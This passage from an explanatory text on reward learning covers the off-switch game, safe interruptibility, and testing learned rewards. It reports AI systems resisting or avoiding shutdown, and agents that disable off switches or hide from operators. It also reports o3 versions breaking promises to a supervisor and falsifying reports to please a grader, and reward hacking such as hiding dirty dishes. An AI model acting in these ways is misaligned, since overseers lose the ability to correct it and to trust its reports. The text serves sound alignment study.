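These examples are small, and their agents find the best policy because the designers gave them every relevant fact. Recent evidence that training can teach a capable system to pursue its judge's approval comes from language models, which don't choose actions from a table of Q-values. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

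A model that acts to score well with its grader (the software that scores its answers) and a model that acts as its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model different beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then shows whether the grader or OpenAI's leadership has more influence on the model.

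In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task completed, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where models could falsify a report, the gap was also much larger for the late version than for the early one.

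Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and mixed on others. Their choices between the other three changed comparatively little. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known party, and the method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

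This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. It isn't evidence of tampering, because the models followed the grader's supposed wishes without trying to change them, and it doesn't show that a Q-learner would develop the same tendency. But it does make it look risky to assume that an agent that behaves well under supervision has learned what its supervisors want.

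### The off-switch game

If an agent may have learned the wrong reward, people need to be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that is unsure of its reward would let them. In their model, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

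Suppose the act is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the act goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision contains information it lacks, which is also why the fence robot asked about the colour.

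Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. By the same calculation, if the robot gives a good outcome a probability p of at least one half, waiting is better when the human's error rate e is lower than 1 − p, the probability that the act is bad. As the robot learns and becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes. At p = 0.95 it defers only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time, and at p = 1 only to someone who is never wrong.

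Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar result for a robot whose belief about the act's value follows a bell curve with mean m and variance σ². Their humans are more likely to err when little is at stake. The advantage of waiting is

σ² × (human's average sensitivity to the act's value) − |m| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The first term is the benefit of the human's information, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's use of the switch would give it almost no information.

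A designer can make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot may then wait when acting would be better. Suppose the evidence supports p = 0.9 and the human errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7. A robot with p fixed at 0.5 will wait, and lose 1 on average. That loss may be acceptable for the protection that deferring provides, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

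As in the fence example, an agent that runs ordinary Q-learning on the mean reward undervalues waiting. It values the act at 2 even after the human has approved it, so it values waiting for a perfect human at only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and bypasses the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for robots that estimate people's preferences with machine learning. When the human is imperfectly rational, such a robot will leave the switch alone only if its model includes uncertainty.

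### When the human and the robot see different things

In the off-switch game, the human knows the value of the robot's proposed action. In a partially observable version, the human and the robot may each know something the other doesn't, so the robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even when the human is perfectly rational.

Suppose the household robot is deciding whether to throw away a box. The robot can see whether the box is empty or full of papers, but only the owner knows whether she has finished with the papers. All four combinations are equally likely. Throwing away an empty box is worth 4. Throwing away papers is worth 10 if she has finished with them and −10 if she hasn't.

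If the robot always waits for permission, an owner who still needs her papers would get an average of (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3 by saying yes, so she says no. For a robot holding an empty box, waiting is therefore worth only 2, while acting immediately is worth 4. Both do best when the robot throws away empty boxes without asking and asks only about papers. A robot that is only 90% sure the box is empty still does better by not asking (3.6 against 2.3).

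In this case the robot's independence serves its owner, and the robot could simply tell her what is in the box. But a robot with the same policy and a faulty sensor would bypass her just as confidently. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down when a vigilant human would want it to. Two of them are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

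### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the original name for assistance games), Carey (2017) objects that these results hold only if the designers have given the robot a correct model. An off switch is meant to stop the robot when something else has failed, and the model may be what failed.

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ. With probability 0.1, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54 and so always more than the safe action. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but nothing the human does could change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ = 1, the human loses 50. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's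 expected payoff is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey then considers some repairs:

- If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can tell the robot to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9.
- If the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, the faulty robot does so, and the game is worth less than 0 again.
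- If the designers pay the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the game is worth 0.
- If they pay it exactly what it expected to earn by continuing, the result depends on trifles. The repair works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly, and fails if it is slightly profitable.

Carey built the example to make a point, and it doesn't show how often such errors would occur. Even so, the objection is strong, because the off-switch theorem doesn't cover a robot whose candidate rewards are all wrong. Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component instead of a complete and correct model of human values.

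*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a more recent result, shows how much an accurate model can achieve. Here, "corrigible" means that the human can steer the robot to any goal, and there is no off switch. In the paper, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, starting with two already in place. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

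Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 0.2. The human puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes people ignore its presence, it expects everyone who wants the first shape to do this, along with half of those who want the second. The probability rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the robot still builds the second shape. It would also have built the second shape if the human had put the block on top. Whenever the initial probability is below one third, no move by the human leads this robot to build the first shape.

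The robot can solve this by assuming that people act to teach it, as in the kitchen example with soup and sandwiches. Someone who wants the second shape can signal it clearly by putting the block on top, so the robot can infer with certainty from a single block at the side that the person wants the first shape. The paper proves that this gives the best possible strategy for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the human. The computation time is proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions, which avoids the usual difficulty of planning over beliefs.

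The proof assumes a perfectly rational human. A person who wants the second shape may well start at the side without considering what the robot will infer, and the robot will then confidently build the wrong shape. The method makes the robot more responsive to people, which is an improvement when they know how it will interpret their actions.

### Interrupting a Q-learner

Q-learning offers another route to accepting correction, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls ignorance. Q-learning behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, so it disregards the possibility that someone will override it, and the robot doesn't need to understand why anyone would stop it.

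In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) formalized this as a theorem. They model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with one the operator has chosen. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite any number of interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

The household robot can sweep the hall for a reward of 5 or go to the kitchen and wash the dishes for 10, with γ = 0.9. On half of its visits to the kitchen, the owner makes it stop, which ends the day with a reward of 0. In the Q-table, stopping is worth 0 and washing is worth 10. The target for going to the kitchen uses the higher of these values, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 5 for sweeping, and the robot keeps going there. According to its Q-values, it would gain nothing from a button that disables the interruptions.

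SARSA gives a different result because its target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Half the time, that action is stopping. The trip is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the robot sweeps the hall to avoid the owner. If it could disable the interruptions in one step, it would, since that is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Orseau and Armstrong repaired SARSA by changing the target during an interruption to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

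Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, the theorem has three of its own:

- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's random exploration fades over time, but slowly enough that it still tries everything infinitely often despite the interruptions.
- The probability that a press of the button takes effect stays below 1 while the agent is learning, and approaches 1 over time.

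The last condition is there because an agent that people always stop in the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The condition also means the agent sometimes ignores the button. In one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the agent ignores it with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 10% on the 100th visit and 1% on the 10,000th. A designer can scale these probabilities down by a constant factor, but exploration then takes longer. Even a 1% chance may be too high for a robot that could hurt someone.

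A Q-learner's response to interruption also depends on how engineers implement it. Suppose the owner switches the robot off in the corridor on half of its trips to the kitchen, and the software records each of those trips as ending the day with zero reward. This makes the interruption part of the environment, so going to the kitchen is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to a Q-learner too. It will therefore sweep the hall or, if it can, disable the switch.

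Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, such as policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible. Their proof for Q-learning requires a table of Q-values, so it doesn't cover deep Q-networks.

They also assume that the operator has designed a correct reward. An interruption then contains no information about the task, so the robot is right to ignore it afterwards. With a learned reward, the owner may be pressing the button because the estimate is wrong, and a robot that ignores the press will try the same thing again. If the software counts each press as disapproval, the robot can learn from it, but it can also raise its reward by working where nobody can reach the button, which makes the learning process riggable again.

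## Testing the trained agent

An agent can score highly under its learned reward while doing something nobody wants. To catch this, a tester needs a measure that the agent didn't learn from. Real people can't provide an exact one, because nobody can write down the true reward. Testing therefore starts with a simulated teacher, a program that answers the agent's questions using a true reward hidden from the agent.

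### What to record

At regular intervals, the tester pauses training and runs the agent for some episodes without exploration. Three numbers are worth recording each time:

- the nominal value, which is the average discounted total under the current reward model;
- the true value, which scores the same episodes with the teacher's reward;
- the agreement, which is the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model and the teacher prefer the same clip.

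*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) tested its robot policies on 20 episodes every 10,000 steps and tracked agreement. It then chose settings in two ways, by the highest true return and by the highest agreement. Only the second way would be possible with real people.

A true value is hard to interpret on its own, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) divides it by what the same kind of agent earns when trained on the true reward. If that agent earns 800 and the one with the learned reward earns 600, the score is 0.75. A low score suggests that the learned reward is the problem, because the algorithm can evidently do the task when it has the true reward.

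With a Q-learner, the tester should also compare the Q-value at the start of an episode with the discounted reward that follows. The dishwasher robot's Q-table predicted 6 and the robot got −8 or −10, so its Q-values were wrong. If the prediction is accurate under the learned reward but the true value is low, the problem is in the reward model, and more Q-learning won't help.

### Reading the record

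If the nominal value rises while the true value falls, the agent has found behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, as the household robot did when it hid dirty dishes. Refitting can change the reward's scale, so nominal values from before and after a refit aren't directly comparable. To compare agents across refits, the tester can save copies of the agent and score them all with one saved reward model.

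Q-values that jump each time the reward model is refitted can have a harmless cause. The tester can check by scoring the same stored clips with the old and new reward models. If the new scores are roughly the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, rescaling the reward should stop the jumps. If the clips' ranking has changed, agreement with held-out human answers shows whether the new model is better or has overfitted the latest answers. Q-values that keep drifting long after a refit probably still reflect the old reward.

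A reward model can also fit held-out feedback well and still produce poor behaviour. If only 10 of 1,000 held-out comparisons show the robot hiding dishes, a model that gets all ten wrong can still match the teacher's choices 99% of the time. Q-learning will then train the robot to hide dishes. The held-out set therefore needs recent clips of the agent as well as old ones.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar failure in a gridworld. Its reward model was trained on an expert's moves and closely matched the true reward on those moves, but it had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the world, an agent guided by the model would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and earned a true return of 0.

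### Teachers that make mistakes

The test is too easy if the teacher giving the agent feedback never makes mistakes. B-Pref is a benchmark with six simulated teachers, and Abdelkareem and colleagues call it the first to allow consistent comparisons of methods that learn from human feedback without having to collect that expensive feedback.

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
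| Stoc | Answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often gets close pairs wrong |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

For the Myopic teacher, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

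Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' policy-gradient method, which they called PrefPPO, on two walking-robot tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE usually did better. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, which has to pick a winner even when the clips are almost equally good.

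Rare mistakes by the teacher can do a lot of damage because of how reward models learn. Suppose the model correctly scores one clip 10 points higher than another. A right answer from the teacher adds about 0.00005 to the training loss, and a wrong one adds 10. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the loss for that pair is smallest when the gap is only 2.2. Lee and colleagues tried a common remedy, training as though each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, but it barely helped.

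The benchmark changes one thing about the teacher at a time, so failures are easy to trace. It does not test whether a learned reward still works in a new environment. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, so its scores are only indirect evidence about ordinary Q-learning.

Later benchmarks test for different weaknesses. In 2022, Pan and colleagues used a suite of control tasks that start with badly written rewards. RewardBench 2 tests language reward models on skills such as factuality, mathematics and safety.

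### Training a fresh agent

An agent that learned alongside its reward model may behave well partly because of the sequence of reward models it trained on. The relearning test checks for this by freezing the final reward model, training a new agent on it from scratch, and scoring that agent with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues did this briefly for Atari games, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is a full study of it.

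Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,000 comparisons per run. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five fresh agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the fresh agents performed worse.

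McKinney and colleagues suggest that the choice of clips shown to the teacher caused this. A well-trained agent mostly produces good clips, so the reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running. A new agent starts by flailing, and the reward model has received little feedback on how to get from flailing to running.

They also tested a tabular version of soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, with relabelled experience. In a 10 × 10 grid, longer training did not significantly harm the fresh agents. This may be because a tabular agent either finds the best policy for each new reward or explores too little to learn anything, so its performance has little chance to decline gradually.

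But the table did not prevent every failure. In a larger grid, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the teacher saw few clips of the other room. With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The network had assigned high rewards to places the original agent rarely visited. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so testing them alone would have missed the problem.

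To rule out bad luck in training, the tester should use several random seeds and train some fresh agents on the true reward for comparison. If the relearning test fails, designers shouldn't restart the Q-network on that reward model or use the model to train a different robot. They can still keep the original agent's policy, because the failure doesn't mean that the agent is bad.

Comparing the learned and true rewards directly would be quicker. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method called EPIC, which removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale, and then measures the remaining gap over a chosen set of transitions. In McKinney and colleagues' small grid, this gap began to grow after 400,000 steps, although the fresh agents behaved just as well. EPIC is therefore useful as a warning, but it can't replace training an agent.

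### Repairing a written reward

When a test exposes a bad reward, designers don't have to start again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the reward that somebody wrote and learn a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats three steps:

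1. It trains a policy on the repaired reward, with g starting at 0.
2. A simulated teacher compares whole episodes from this policy with episodes from a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. It fits g to all the comparisons so far.

The loss for g has three terms. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second keeps g close to 0 on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The third keeps g close to 0 on the better episode of each pair that the written reward ranks wrongly. Suppose the written reward gives 10 for hiding the dishes and 8 for washing them. Adding 3 to washing or subtracting 3 from hiding would correct the ranking. The loss favours subtracting, because written rewards usually go wrong by overrating something. The second and third terms fade over time in case that assumption is false.

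Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from the suite that Pan and colleagues used:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can merge |
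| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered if the agent visits a sprinkler | Never waters them all |

By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. The experiments trained the policies with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and used only three random seeds. They show that the reward was repaired well enough for PPO, but not that a Q-learner would do equally well.

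An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, showed that removing both extra terms from the loss made performance lower and less stable on every task. Removing just one did harm only on the pandemic and insulin tasks. The choice of comparisons also mattered. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also learns a correction to a written reward and reports that its method works well even when the written reward is defective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the new loss to their version of that method, but it still needed more comparisons than Preference-Based Reward Repair on every task except traffic. Their version selected the episodes on which its reward networks disagreed most, whereas Preference-Based Reward Repair always compared the current policy with the reference policy.

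They then ran the relearning test on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. New policies did nearly as well as possible on all three. When training continued well beyond the usual number of steps, results stayed the same or improved for traffic and the pandemic, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. They advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair were trained. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the flaw in the reward, and with a stronger algorithm the policy could start to get worse in fewer steps.

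### Over-optimisation and ensembles

The insulin result is an example of over-optimisation, where further training on an imperfect reward lowers the true value. It can happen even if the reward model's errors are random.

Suppose a familiar action is worth 1, which the model estimates correctly, and 100 unfamiliar actions are worth 0. If the model's errors on the unfamiliar actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of those 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average. An agent that finds this estimate will abandon the familiar action, and the true value it gets will fall from 1 to 0 even though the estimated value has risen to 2.5. With 10,000 unfamiliar actions, the highest estimate averages 3.9. A more thorough search therefore makes the error larger, and Q-learning searches for the highest value in every update.

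Averaging several reward networks helps if their errors are independent. Averaging nine cuts the standard deviation to a third and lowers the highest of the 100 estimates to about 0.8, so the agent will usually keep the familiar action. But if the networks share half of their error variance, the highest estimate won't fall below about 1.8, however many networks are averaged.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for language models. With n unbiased reward models, the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the models share a bias, training converges to the best policy for their biased average.

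Experiments with language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles hold up better when their members are pretrained separately than when they all start from one pretrained model, though separately pretrained members still share some failures. It also reports Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that disagreement between fine-tuned copies of one language model was only weakly related to actual error. Asking people about the cases with the most disagreement worked no better than asking about random cases.

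On B-Pref's four-legged robot, by contrast, questions chosen by disagreement worked better than random ones. The networks in that ensemble were small and didn't share a pretrained model, which may explain the difference. Ensembles are worth using, and they fixed the problem in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them to prevent over-optimisation. Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend collecting new feedback on the agent's current behaviour, which can correct an error that every network shares.

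### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

A reward model's preferences should stay the same when only irrelevant details change. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested this on models that score chatbot answers. It took pairs of answers that a model had ranked correctly, found the words that most affected the scores, and had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning. It repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times.

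| Reward model | Correct rankings flipped by rewording | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 83.0% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 27.8% |

The software searched for wordings that would flip rankings, so these figures don't mean that a random rewording flips 40% of them. The weakness still matters because reinforcement learning also searches for high scores. Scoring high on the benchmark did little to prevent it.

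The paper also describes a detector trained on the reward model's internal activity. For the Llama model, the detector recognised 94.6% of cases correctly when GPT-4o wrote the new wordings, but only 72.5% when Claude wrote them. A correction to the scores restored the right ranking for only 20.5% of the reworded pairs. A comparable test for a robot would change the floor colour or the camera angle and check whether the reward model still scores the same clip higher.

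### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value rises, true value falls | Over-optimisation | Get new feedback on the agent's latest behaviour |
| Q-values jump at every refit | Reward scale has shifted, or its ranking has changed | Score the same clips with both reward models |
| Q-values don't match the rewards that follow | Old rewards, hidden state or divergence | Freeze the reward and keep training |
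| High agreement, poor behaviour | Held-out clips miss what the agent now does | Test on recent clips |
| Original agent does well, fresh agents fail | Too little feedback on poor or unusual behaviour | Compare with fresh agents trained on the true reward |
| Verdict changes with irrelevant details | Reward model relies on superficial cues | Change only those details and score again |
| Agent prefers one source of feedback | It is steering what it learns | Let it choose between judges who disagree, as in the two-parents gridworld |

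### What simulated teachers can't show

Passing these tests with a simulated teacher shows that the method can recover a reward from that teacher's kind of answers, but real people may answer differently. All six B-Pref teachers add up the rewards in a clip, and Knox and colleagues found that a different rule fits people's answers better. Partly for this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had their teacher compare whole episodes, although this makes it harder to identify which step was at fault.

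People's mistakes also follow patterns. Suppose 100 of a teacher's 1,000 answers are wrong. If the errors are spread at random, the right answers will outnumber the wrong ones for nearly every kind of behaviour. But if all 100 are about hidden dishes, the reward model learns that hiding dishes is good. The Mistake teacher makes only random errors. B-Pref's teachers also don't get tired, change their minds or judge the agent by how much it has improved.

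A trial with people therefore has to come afterwards, and it needs a substitute for the true value. One option is to use judges who never trained the agent and can see more than its trainers did, which for the household robot should at least include looking inside the cupboards.
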